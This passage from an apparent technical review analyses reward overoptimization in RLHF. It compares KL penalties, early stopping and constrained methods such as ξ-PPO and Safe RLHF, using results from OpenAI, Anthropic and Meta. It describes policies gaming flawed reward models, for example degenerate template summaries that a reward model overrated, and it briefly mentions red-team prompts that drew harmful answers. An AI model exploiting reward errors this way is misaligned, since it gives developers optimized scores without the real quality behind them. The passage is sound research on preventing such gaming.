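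The researchers also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for about 384,000 steps, three times the original length, with three seeds and the same settings. ξ-PPO was more stable. This supports the argument that fixed weights suit only one length of training, while a reward target stays the same at any length. But one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable at roughly twice the original length, and its METEOR score fell below the target along with a drop in its evaluation score. Three runs are too few to show how common such failures are, which a developer would need to know before leaving ξ-PPO running unattended.

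Two further tests with ξ-PPO examined the choice of targets. Lowering both proxy points by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first, because the policy met the easier targets sooner and could start reducing its KL, but the score leveled off at a lower value. Raising both by 10% also made the result worse. Moskovitz and colleagues report that training then ignored KL and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, as one would expect if the KL weight had gone to zero. The joint proxy points also led to better results than the two separate peaks, which justified the extra work of fitting a surface.

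The 10% test shows that a moderate error in the targets matters. The 2022 gold-reward curve left much more room for error in a KL threshold. A reward target may need to be more exact because reward changes much less than KL during training. In the plot of the single-reward runs, METEOR ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23, so a 10% error at 0.23 is almost half of that range.

### Searching for thresholds during training

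Finding proxy points with ten separate runs took a lot of compute even at this scale, since each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers therefore also tried to find the thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum by comparing values, without gradients.

For two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on a plot of one reward against the other. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and the evaluation metric scores the result. The search then replaces the worst pair. With invented numbers, let the three pairs (intent first, then METEOR) be

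- (0.42, 0.18), with a score of 0.60,
- (0.46, 0.18), with a score of 0.63,
- (0.44, 0.21), with a score of 0.66.

The midpoint of the two better pairs is (0.45, 0.195). Reflecting the worst pair through it gives (0.48, 0.21), and the policy is trained towards those values next. If this pair is the best so far, the search tries a point twice as far from the midpoint, at (0.51, 0.225). If it does badly, the search tries a point between the midpoint and the worst pair, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair. The search returns the best pair it has found, which may not be the last one it tried.

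To work well, the search had to begin with a triangle of threshold pairs close to the starting policy's scores, because randomly chosen pairs often included ones that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers allowed at most an eighth of the run for each pair, and reused an old score when a new pair was within 5% of one the policy had already reached.

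A search run lasted 256,000 steps, twice as long as an ordinary run. Ten tuning runs come to 1.28 million steps, five times as many as one search. The search ended with strong evaluation scores, which makes it the most practical result in the paper for anyone who can measure quality during training. But each pair could take up to an eighth of the run, so a search in which every pair used its full allowance would test only eight pairs, including the three in the first triangle. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, while at least one settled on a lower local peak. In another, the policy passed through a region of high quality on its way to the next pair, but the search did not measure quality there.

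Moskovitz and colleagues add that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so there was a moderate chance that the first triangle already contained a good pair. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs near the starting policy would show how much the search contributed.

They also tested the search with BLEU as a third reward. With three seeds, the search scored higher than PPO, whose weights they had tuned over 15 runs, and used a third of the total training steps. However, BLEU and SacreBLEU together make up a third of the evaluation score, so raising the BLEU reward directly raised part of that score. The test suggests that the search can handle three thresholds, but it provides less evidence about overoptimization.

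### True scores and the guarantee of convergence

Every method in the paper needs some measure of true quality, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. They suggest pausing training periodically to have human raters or another AI system judge quality.

The sample responses show how much the comparison of methods depends on the quality of those measurements. In one prompt, a doctor has just told a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary, and the model writes the patient's reply. In ξ-PPO's reply, the patient asks the doctor about a fever, as a doctor would ask a patient, and the reply scores 0.70. In the reply from the threshold-search policy, the patient complains of feeling unwell, which fits the conversation better but scores only 0.66. These are single examples, but the worse reply scores higher by a margin as large as many of the differences between methods.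 Human judges might rank the methods quite differently.

The mathematical guarantee is also limited. If training could adjust the probabilities of behavior directly, alternating updates to the policy and the multipliers would converge, but only on average. For example, if intent alternates between 0.40 and 0.56 during a run, its average of 0.48 is exactly on target, but any checkpoint the developer keeps will miss the target by 0.08. Real training updates a network's weights instead, and even the guarantee for averages then needs further assumptions. One earlier result that the paper cites bounds the error in meeting the constraints by a multiple of 1/K^(1/4) after K updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

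*ReLOAD* (2023), an earlier paper by Moskovitz and other colleagues, presents a method whose final policy and multipliers provably converge, at least when training adjusts the probabilities of behavior directly. Its updates are "optimistic", meaning they use recent gradients to predict the next one, which damps the oscillation. The researchers did not use this method in the dialogue experiments and leave that to future work.

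### Comparison with a KL penalty

In theory, ξ-PPO and a KL penalty can produce the same policies. For fixed multipliers, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is

π_ref(y) · exp(μ₁·r₁(y) + μ₂·r₂(y)) / Z.

This is also the optimum for ordinary training on a composite reward with weights w₁ and w₂ and penalty coefficient λ, if w₁/λ = μ₁ and w₂/λ = μ₂. In the earlier example with answers A and B, requiring an average reward of 0.73 gives the same policy as setting λ to 1. With constraints, the developer specifies the level of each reward, and the weights are found during training.

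The researchers suspect that changing the weights during training is itself an advantage. They note that fixing the weights at their ideal values need not lead to the same solution, and *ReLOAD* found in experiments that training this way did not match its own method. In general, several policies can do equally well under fixed weights, and some of them violate the constraints. But the objective in the dialogue experiment includes a KL term, which makes the optimum unique. Any advantage of changing the weights there must come from how training proceeds, as it did in the experiments with reference resets.

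Another possible explanation is that the PPO baseline was tuned less thoroughly. The ten trial runs varied the weights on the two rewards, but the paper lists only one KL target, 0.5. With an adaptive KL coefficient, doubling both weights makes little difference in the end, because the coefficient rises until KL returns to its target. Only the ratio of the weights matters. Four of the ten trials weighted the two rewards equally, so the search covered seven different ratios at one level of KL, while ξ-PPO could settle at any KL. A fairer test would also tune PPO's KL target.

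The paper also compares methods by training steps rather than at equal KL, so its results don't show whether constraints raise the KL–gold frontier, which Gao and colleagues could not shift with a penalty. A higher frontier would be less surprising with two rewards than with one. If the fixed weights are wrong, part of the policy's KL comes from increasing a reward that has stopped being useful, so better weights would improve quality at the same KL even if the penalty itself made no difference.

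The proxy points come from runs without a KL penalty. In the 2022 experiment, gold reward peaked at a higher proxy reward in penalized runs than in unpenalized ones. If the same were true here, the proxy points would be too low for ξ-PPO, which keeps KL as small as it can. The poor result with targets 10% higher suggests that any such shift was small, unless those targets could not be reached.

Kwa and colleagues proved that KL penalties can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, and constraints on average rewards have the same weakness. This could not happen here because METEOR and intent both lie between 0 and 1, but a learned reward model with no upper limit would need a cap on individual rewards as well as a constraint on their average.

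### Comparison with early stopping

The paper does not test early stopping as a separate method, but its plots suggest how it would have compared with ξ-PPO. The ten PPO weightings reach at most about 0.66 during training, and the single-reward runs also peak at about 0.66, whereas the plot that includes the constrained methods extends to about 0.70. Stopping one of those PPO runs at its best point would therefore probably not have matched ξ-PPO, though early stopping with better weights might have come closer.

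Early stopping is easier to set up because it needs quality checks during one run but doesn't need proxy points. The threshold search also needs quality checks, but it uses them to adjust the thresholds, so it can reach combinations of rewards that a run with fixed weights never would.

This advantage mostly disappears with only one reward. A developer who knows the proxy point can prevent most of the damage by ending the run when the reward reaches it, and a constraint mainly adds the chance to keep training while KL falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later used the constrained method with one learned reward model and the most conservative proxy point from several runs. The case for constraints is stronger when several rewards peak at different times, particularly if the developer can't predict how long training will last.

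## Constrained training of larger assistants

Since the dialogue experiment with GPT-2, researchers have applied constraints to models with 7 billion parameters and to rewards learned from preferences. In the closest retest of a reward ceiling, the ceiling held, but the gold reward kept changing. A different constraint, which limits the harm in a model's answers while training maximizes their helpfulness, did well in human evaluations. This is little evidence about reward ceilings, because a limit on harm does not stop a helpfulness reward from rising past the point where it is informative.

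### A reward ceiling on a 7-billion-parameter model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compared its own method with ξ-PPO, the best method from the dialogue experiment. The policy was Alpaca-7B, a 2023 research model made by fine-tuning Llama on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 57,000 comparisons. The researchers used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them.

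As in the dialogue experiment, the proxy point came from PPO runs without a KL penalty. The researchers used the most conservative value from several runs.

The researchers also changed how ξ-PPO limits its multiplier. Their runs had few steps and large batches, and the original tanh function kept the multiplier high for too long after the reward had met its target. They instead clipped the multiplier at −1 and 1. With a single reward, the weight on staying close to the reference policy is 1 minus the multiplier, so it can now drop to exactly zero. When it does, the policy trains like unpenalized PPO until it reaches the target.

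ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward went on changing. The researchers concluded that proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. The length of the responses also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method in the comparison, and the researchers attribute the instability to the use of Lagrange multipliers. Their own method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies.

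### Equal proxy reward, different quality

Responses can change even when the average proxy reward stays fixed. Suppose good and padded answers both have a proxy reward of 2, but good answers have a gold reward of 2 and padded answers have a gold reward of 0. If the share of padded answers grows from 10% to 40%, the average proxy reward stays at 2, but the average gold reward falls from 1.8 to 1.2. In theory, the KL term determines the mix of answers, but only once training has converged.

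The researchers found evidence that proxy scores become less informative during training. They classified responses from ordinary PPO runs by whether every token was reasonably likely in the reward model's training data. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the responses passed this test, but on only 58% when they didn't. The share of responses that failed grew as training went on. If the same happened under ξ-PPO, a given proxy reward would have been a less reliable sign of quality late in the run than early on.

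The paper's own method penalizes these unfamiliar tokens directly. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. When it gives a token a probability below 1 in 10,000, the policy's training assigns a value of −15, lower than any reward, to everything after that token. Familiar responses keep their normal value, so the method needs no proxy point.

Even if the ceiling had worked as intended, it could hardly have beaten early stopping here, because the experiment used only one reward and took its proxy point from the peak of an unpenalized run.

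The paper includes another test without a gold model, but this one omits ξ-PPO. The paper calls it a human evaluation, although the judge was GPT-4o. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. The paper's method won 57.5% and 61.5% at the same checkpoints. Stopping PPO after 79 steps would have avoided the decline, but the result would have been barely better than the starting model. The test covered only two checkpoints, however, so it could have missed an earlier peak.

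### Safe RLHF's limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a constraint to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Because the two often conflict, the researchers had crowdworkers judge them separately. The workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

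An ordinary reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings and also from the safety labels. For each response, its loss included an extra term,

−log σ(C) if the response was unsafe, and −log σ(−C) if it was safe.

Because of this term, a response with a cost of 0 is on the border between safe and unsafe, and σ(C) estimates the probability that a worker would call a response with cost C unsafe. At a cost of −3, that probability is about 5%. A developer can therefore choose a cost threshold before training by deciding how much harm is acceptable, instead of finding it by experiment.

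Training maximizes the average reward R while keeping the average cost C at or below a threshold c. This limit is weaker than requiring every response to be safe, which the researchers would have preferred but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce. If 80% of responses have a cost of −6 and 20% have a cost of 3, the average is −4.2, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though a fifth of the responses are harmful.

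### The update rule

At each step, PPO trains the policy to increase

(R − μC)/(1 + μ) − (λ/2) · log(π/π_ref),

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost and λ is the KL coefficient. Dividing by 1 + μ prevents a large multiplier from drowning out the KL penalty. The multiplier then changes according to

ln μ ← ln μ + η · μ · (average cost − c),

with η as its learning rate and a moving average of recent costs.

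The second round of training used a cost limit of c = −3 and η = 0.04, with μ starting at 0.5. An average cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 4, so ln μ rises by 0.08 and μ becomes 0.54. If the average cost then drops to −4, μ falls to 0.53.

Because the rule changes the logarithm of the multiplier μ, μ always stays positive. Training can therefore push cost down but never up, whereas ξ-PPO can push its rewards in either direction. The multiplier also grows by a smaller percentage when it is small. When the limit is exceeded by 4, one update raises a multiplier of 2 by 38% but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 1.6%. The multiplier may therefore be slow to respond to new harm after a long period of safe behavior.

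### Three rounds judged by people

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B and producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they collected responses from the current model, had workers label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. For example, when they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it refused but then suggested several weapons.

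The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Each round used new reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.1, with KL measured from the previous round's model. This effectively reset the reference each time, so the final model could move much further from Alpaca-7B than one round with the same coefficient would have allowed.

Human evaluators compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the gains were 245 and 268 points. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Many of the prompts were designed to elicit harmful responses, so neither figure describes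 ordinary use.

The human labels are good evidence that the policy did not just learn to exploit errors in the cost model. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint, because the three rounds also introduced new data, new reward models and new reference policies. People evaluated only the final model from each round, so the evaluation can't show whether stopping earlier would have worked equally well.

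The researchers tested the constraint more directly by training on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low values improved one quality but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the changing multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight gives the same optimum as the constraint, but the best weight may have fallen between the values they tried. The fixed-weight formula also lacks the constrained method's division by 1 + μ. Unless the researchers rescaled it otherwise, raising ν made the KL penalty relatively weaker, which would account for part of the difference.

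### Reward ceilings and limits on other values

Safe RLHF limits harm according to how much the developer will accept, but it doesn't cap the helpfulness reward at the point beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality. Once the average cost is within its limit, the multiplier shrinks and training keeps raising the helpfulness reward, with little besides the KL penalty to restrain it.

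Suppose true helpfulness peaks when R is 4, but training continues until R is 6, perhaps by making harmless answers longer and more confident. If the average cost stays at −4 throughout, a limit of −3 is never violated, so the constraint doesn't prevent the overoptimization. A ceiling of 4 on R would push the reward back down.

A threshold on harm can still prevent one kind of overoptimization. A model that kept minimizing cost might refuse almost everything, but with a threshold, the pressure to reduce cost fades once the policy meets it. Dai and colleagues saw this in the third round, when training mostly maintained harmlessness rather than increasing it. But they chose the threshold to set a level of safety and did not measure where the cost model's scores stopped being accurate.

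In these experiments, human judges evaluated only the limit on harm. The evidence on reward ceilings comes from automatic text metrics in the dialogue experiment and from a gold reward model in the Alpaca retest. Safe RLHF's human evaluations therefore do not show that proxy points work as ceilings for learned rewards.

### Whether the final model meets the constraint

Both kinds of constraint rely on Lagrange multipliers, which can oscillate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit. As in the dialogue experiment, standard theory guarantees convergence only on average, not for the last model of a run.

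*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the problem with a simple case. One variable, x, changes to increase the product xy, while another, y, changes to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous updates spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.6, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.6²), or about 1.17.

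Their remedy is an optimistic update of the kind used in *ReLOAD*. In place of the current constraint violation g_t, the multiplier responds to

2g_t − g_(t−1).

In the earlier invented example, intent rose from 0.08 below its target to 0.06 above it, and the ordinary update lowered the multiplier only from 0.60 to 0.30. The optimistic update uses 2 × (−0.06) − 0.08 = −0.20. With the same learning rate of 5, this lowers the multiplier from 0.60 to −0.40, so training starts to lower intent at once, two updates sooner than with the ordinary update.

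Li and colleagues prove that if training can set the probability of every response directly, the last policy and its multipliers converge to the exact solution, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step. The proof requires bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one policy that meets all the constraints with some margin.

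For a neural network, the proof guarantees convergence only to a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the error in each update. The bound can be loose. If ρ is 0.99, the remaining error can be up to 200 times the error term for a single step.

The theorem is stated for minimum reward levels, but it also covers maximums, because a maximum on a reward is a minimum on its negative. It does not directly cover ξ-PPO, which requires each reward to equal its target, because the theorem needs a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin, and no policy can be both above and below the same target. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the same kind of update would remove the instability that Moskovitz and colleagues saw in long ξ-PPO runs, although it might reduce it.

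Related work concerns different guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes that every policy used during training, including those run only to collect feedback, should satisfy the harm limits.

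Li and colleagues tested their method on a problem with two possible answers, where the policy may give the higher-reward answer at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates converged to the solution. A calculation for small deviations from the solution suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge if both step sizes were below about 0.24.

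The larger test used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The researchers trained the policy with ordinary PPO and made only the multiplier's update optimistic. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version became less safe. However, the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was at least 12 times as high. Smaller steps could probably avoid much of this instability. The scores came from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so they show better control of the constraint but not whether people would prefer the answers.

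## KL settings judged by people in OpenAI's summarizer and InstructGPT

OpenAI has twice published human scores for language models trained with different KL penalties, for a summarizer in 2020 and for InstructGPT in 2022. In both cases, people disliked the models trained hardest against the reward model, and a moderate penalty gave better results. People scored each setting only at the end of a run, so neither sweep shows how an unpenalized run would have done if it had stopped sooner. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the synthetic experiment of 2022, in which a penalty did no better than early stopping.

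### Reddit summaries at increasing divergence

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset in fewer than 48 tokens. They used the standard method, training a reward model on people's choices and then running PPO for a million episodes of one summary each.

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of it, varying only the KL penalty coefficient λ. The paper lists three of these policies, all with 1.3 billion parameters, and includes sample summaries from another that reached a KL divergence of 250 nats.

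| λ | Final KL (nats) | KL expected from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The last column uses the rule derived earlier from the synthetic experiment, that final KL is proportional to 1/λ². For the real policies, halving λ multiplied the KL by five instead of the predicted four, so small changes to the coefficient had large effects.

Labelers compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The reward model's scores also predict how often each policy should win.

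With light optimization, people preferred the summaries to those of the supervised model. With more optimization, the actual win rate fell behind the predicted one and then declined while the prediction kept rising, so the reward model eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences. The paper plots the win rates but does not list them or the KL at which the actual rate peaked.

The summaries from the policy at 250 nats are clearly bad. For a post about a broken fridge, the summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends with a misspelled plea for help. The policy writes almost the same sentence for posts about gymnastics, a job search and a roommate's rent, with the same three question marks and complaint about negative effects. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the gist of each post. The policy had found a template that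 the reward model overrated and filled in the details from each post.

KL adds up over the tokens of a summary, so 250 nats over 48 tokens is 5.2 nats per token. A typical token was therefore about 180 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model. At 19 nats, a typical token was only 1.5 times as likely.

### How far the final summarizers went

The final summarizers were trained with a KL coefficient of λ = 0.05 against updated reward models. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 18 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy at 14. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The smaller policy was thus still much better at 18 nats than a model without reinforcement learning, although a different coefficient might have given a higher win rate.

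These policies were trained against a better reward model than the ones in the sweep. Its training data included about 8,300 new human comparisons between pairs of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats, which helped correct it on the kind of text that optimization produces. The largest safe divergence therefore depends on the reward model as well as the task, and a threshold found with one version may be too strict or too loose for the next.

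The final reward model was less accurate on the optimized policy's summaries, but it still agreed with people more often than not. The 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs written by the supervised model and on 62.3% of pairs written by the policy at a KL of 14 nats. Labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points. The reward model may therefore have declined partly because the comparisons were harder, since two summaries from a well-trained policy tend to be similar in quality.

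The trained policies wrote longer summaries than people did, and adjusting for length lowers their human-judged win rates by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. The reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher about 65% of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

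Stiennon and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling. Labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality when their average proxy rewards were equal, even though PPO had a larger KL from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues later used a gold reward model in place of human labelers, and they too found that the two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward than at equal KL.

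### The InstructGPT sweep

Ouyang and colleagues tested the coefficient on a much wider range of tasks, using prompts from customers. People rated the overall quality of the responses from 1 to 7. The ratings were poor at λ = 0 and λ = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers used 0.02 for their main models and trained every model for 256,000 episodes.

InstructGPT's best coefficient, λ = 0.02, would probably have been a bad choice for the summarizer. If the trend in the table continued, it would have taken the summarizer to a KL of about 120 nats, more than six times that of the final policies. The two projects' reward models were on different scales, InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens, and the summarizer trained for about four times as many episodes, all of which affect λ. A coefficient is hard to interpret without these details, but the resulting KL at least measures how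 far the policy moved from its starting point.

The raters' instructions may also have influenced the result. InstructGPT's labelers were told to put helpfulness first when making the comparisons that trained the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the raters in the sweep followed the later instructions, a policy trained without a KL penalty would have lost points partly because its training had optimized too far for the earlier priorities. A synthetic experiment can't reproduce this mismatch, because the same gold model provides both the training labels and the final scores.

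### Pretraining text as a cure for lost skills

Reinforcement learning also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests that have little to do with what customers ask for. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text of the kind GPT-3 had originally learned from. Training then maximized

E[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref) + γ·E[log π(x)],

where the last average is over passages x from GPT-3's training data and γ sets the weight of this term. The researchers used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining passages for each episode of reinforcement learning.

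The table gives results for the largest models (175 billion parameters), with a few worked examples in the prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
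| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text to PPO training recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation. The PPO runs without this text still had a KL penalty, so the usual penalty had not prevented these losses.

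A stronger KL penalty didn't prevent the drop in benchmark scores either. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and no pretraining text, the researchers raised the KL coefficient λ as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Measuring KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made little difference. When the researchers added pretraining text, both scores recovered at this model size as long as its weight, γ, was 20 or more.

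There are two likely reasons for this. First, the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which are very unlike these tests. All tasks share the network's weights, so training can damage a skill that none of the prompts use, and the penalty won't measure the damage.

Second, the two terms penalize different changes. The KL penalty averages over what the new policy writes, so it only weakly penalizes a policy for dropping a response. In the earlier example with answers A and B, a policy that stops giving B altogether has a KL of only 0.69 nats. The pretraining term averages over existing text, and if half of that text contained B, the term would fall without limit as the probability of B approached zero.

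Human ratings hardly changed with the weight on pretraining text (γ) but did change with the weight on the KL penalty (λ), even when training included pretraining text. The two terms therefore solve different problems, since pretraining text preserves abilities that the reward model doesn't measure, while the KL penalty limits overoptimization of the qualities that the reward model scores. If test scores drop during RLHF, a larger λ may not restore them.

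### Why the unpenalized run could score badly

In the synthetic experiment, which used InstructGPT's prompts, unpenalized policies improved before they got worse. Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings without a penalty (λ = 0). The two results are compatible if the unpenalized InstructGPT run went on for too long.

The invented gold-reward curve from the synthetic experiment shows how this could happen. It peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.79 and returns to zero at about 148 nats. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that ends at 148 nats after 256,000 episodes would pass 20 nats after about 94,000 episodes, or 37% of the way through. At that point the policy is as good as any penalized policy on the curve, but a rater who sees only the final version would find no improvement.

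The other settings fit the same curve. If λ = 0.02 leads to 10 nats, then λ = 0.01 leads to about 40, and the gold rewards are 1.71 and 1.66 respectively, close enough for raters to find both settings about equally good. At λ = 2, the KL would be only about 0.001 nats, so the policy would hardly have changed and gained almost nothing from training. One would therefore expect poor ratings at both ends of the sweep and a broad optimum in the middle even if the penalty were no better than early stopping.

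The unpenalized run ended with poor ratings despite other restraints. PPO's limit on each update applied, because the researchers made eight updates from each batch of responses, and the pretraining text also discouraged large changes. Weak restraints like these may slow overoptimization, but researchers still have to decide when to stop training.

The penalty may still have had an advantage of its own. In the synthetic experiment, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model as the gold model, treating its scores as the truth, but in the human experiment that model was the flawed proxy. If a penalty helped contain that model's errors, people could notice, but the gold scores would not show it.

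### The missing comparison

To settle the question, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout a run with λ = 0, measure the KL of each, and ask people to compare them with the best penalized policies. If the best unpenalized checkpoint did as well as the best penalized policy, early stopping would have been enough. A comparison at equal KL would also show whether penalized and unpenalized training share a frontier when people judge the outputs.

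Neither paper reports this comparison. Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preferences against KL, but they varied KL by changing λ, so their curve describes only one kind of training. Ouyang and colleagues plotted ratings against λ but did not include ratings from earlier in each run.

Two details in the InstructGPT paper come close to a test of early stopping. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining text, the researchers found no benefit in training beyond 256,000 episodes, and doubling the length pushed SQuADv2 and DROP scores slightly below GPT-3's. This suggests that the usual run was long enough, but it doesn't show whether a shorter one would have been better, especially without a penalty. The researchers also used human ratings to choose their final models from runs with different learning rates, and early stopping would mostly require the same kind of selection.

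In the 2026 AlpacaFarm experiments, the best penalized checkpoints beat the best unpenalized ones. These experiments come closest to the missing test, but a language model judged the outputs. We don't know whether people would have found the same gap in OpenAI's runs.

### The cost of asking people

Comparisons of this kind are rare because each point on the curve takes hundreds of human judgments. Suppose people truly prefer a checkpoint to some fixed alternative with probability p. To distinguish this from an even split, a standard test needs about

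n = ((1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

comparisons. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, this is (0.98 + 0.42)²/0.05², or about 780.

| True preference rate | Comparisons for one checkpoint | For ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 1,900 |
| 55% | 780 | 7,800 |
| 52.5% | 3,130 | 31,300 |

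Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The table assumes one training run, but results vary between seeds, so a careful sweep would repeat each setting. With three seeds, ten checkpoints at the 55% level take about 23,500 comparisons, and adding a penalized counterpart for each checkpoint doubles that.

Finding the peak is harder still, because the checkpoints must be compared with each other. If one wins 60% of its comparisons with human-written summaries and another wins 65%, reliably detecting the difference takes about 1,470 comparisons for each. For the three policies in the 2020 table, the data for the next reward model included only 981, 215 and 208 such comparisons. With 208, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points in either direction, so the estimate is precise enough to show a collapse but not to locate a peak.

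OpenAI's full summarization dataset had 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. A single sweep of ten checkpoints would have used the equivalent of an eighth of the full dataset. Testing penalties also takes compute, since every λ requires its own run and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

A developer who only wants a good policy needs fewer labels. On the synthetic curve, stopping at half or twice the ideal KL loses at most about 8% of the peak gold reward. If the peak lies anywhere between 1.25 and 320 nats, one of four checkpoints at 2.5, 10, 40 and 160 nats would therefore be nearly as good as the best. Testing those four at the 55% level takes about 3,100 comparisons. If people can't tell two neighboring checkpoints apart, the developer can keep either. This shortcut assumes that human preferences have as broad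 a peak as the gold reward did, and OpenAI's two sweeps were too coarse to confirm that.

Labels used to find the peak are unavailable for improving the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues collected 8,300 comparisons on their optimized policies' own summaries, which would have been enough for a ten-checkpoint sweep. The team used them as training data instead, which could raise the peak itself. In their tests, however, doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points.

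## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2

In 2022, Anthropic collected human ratings of an assistant at different points in its training. The assistant's KL penalty was so weak that the researchers doubted it was needed, and OpenAI's two sweeps had not shown how people would rate such a policy as it trained. Meta used a stronger penalty and early stopping for Llama 2 in 2023. People liked both assistants, but both companies also kept retraining their reward models on new human comparisons, so these results don't show how much the penalty or early stopping contributed.

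### A penalty that hardly mattered

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one. The reference policy was a language model trained to answer as if every conversation began with examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue.

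Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant with PPO and a KL coefficient λ of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. It was subtracted from the reward model's raw score, where a difference of 0.1 changes the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

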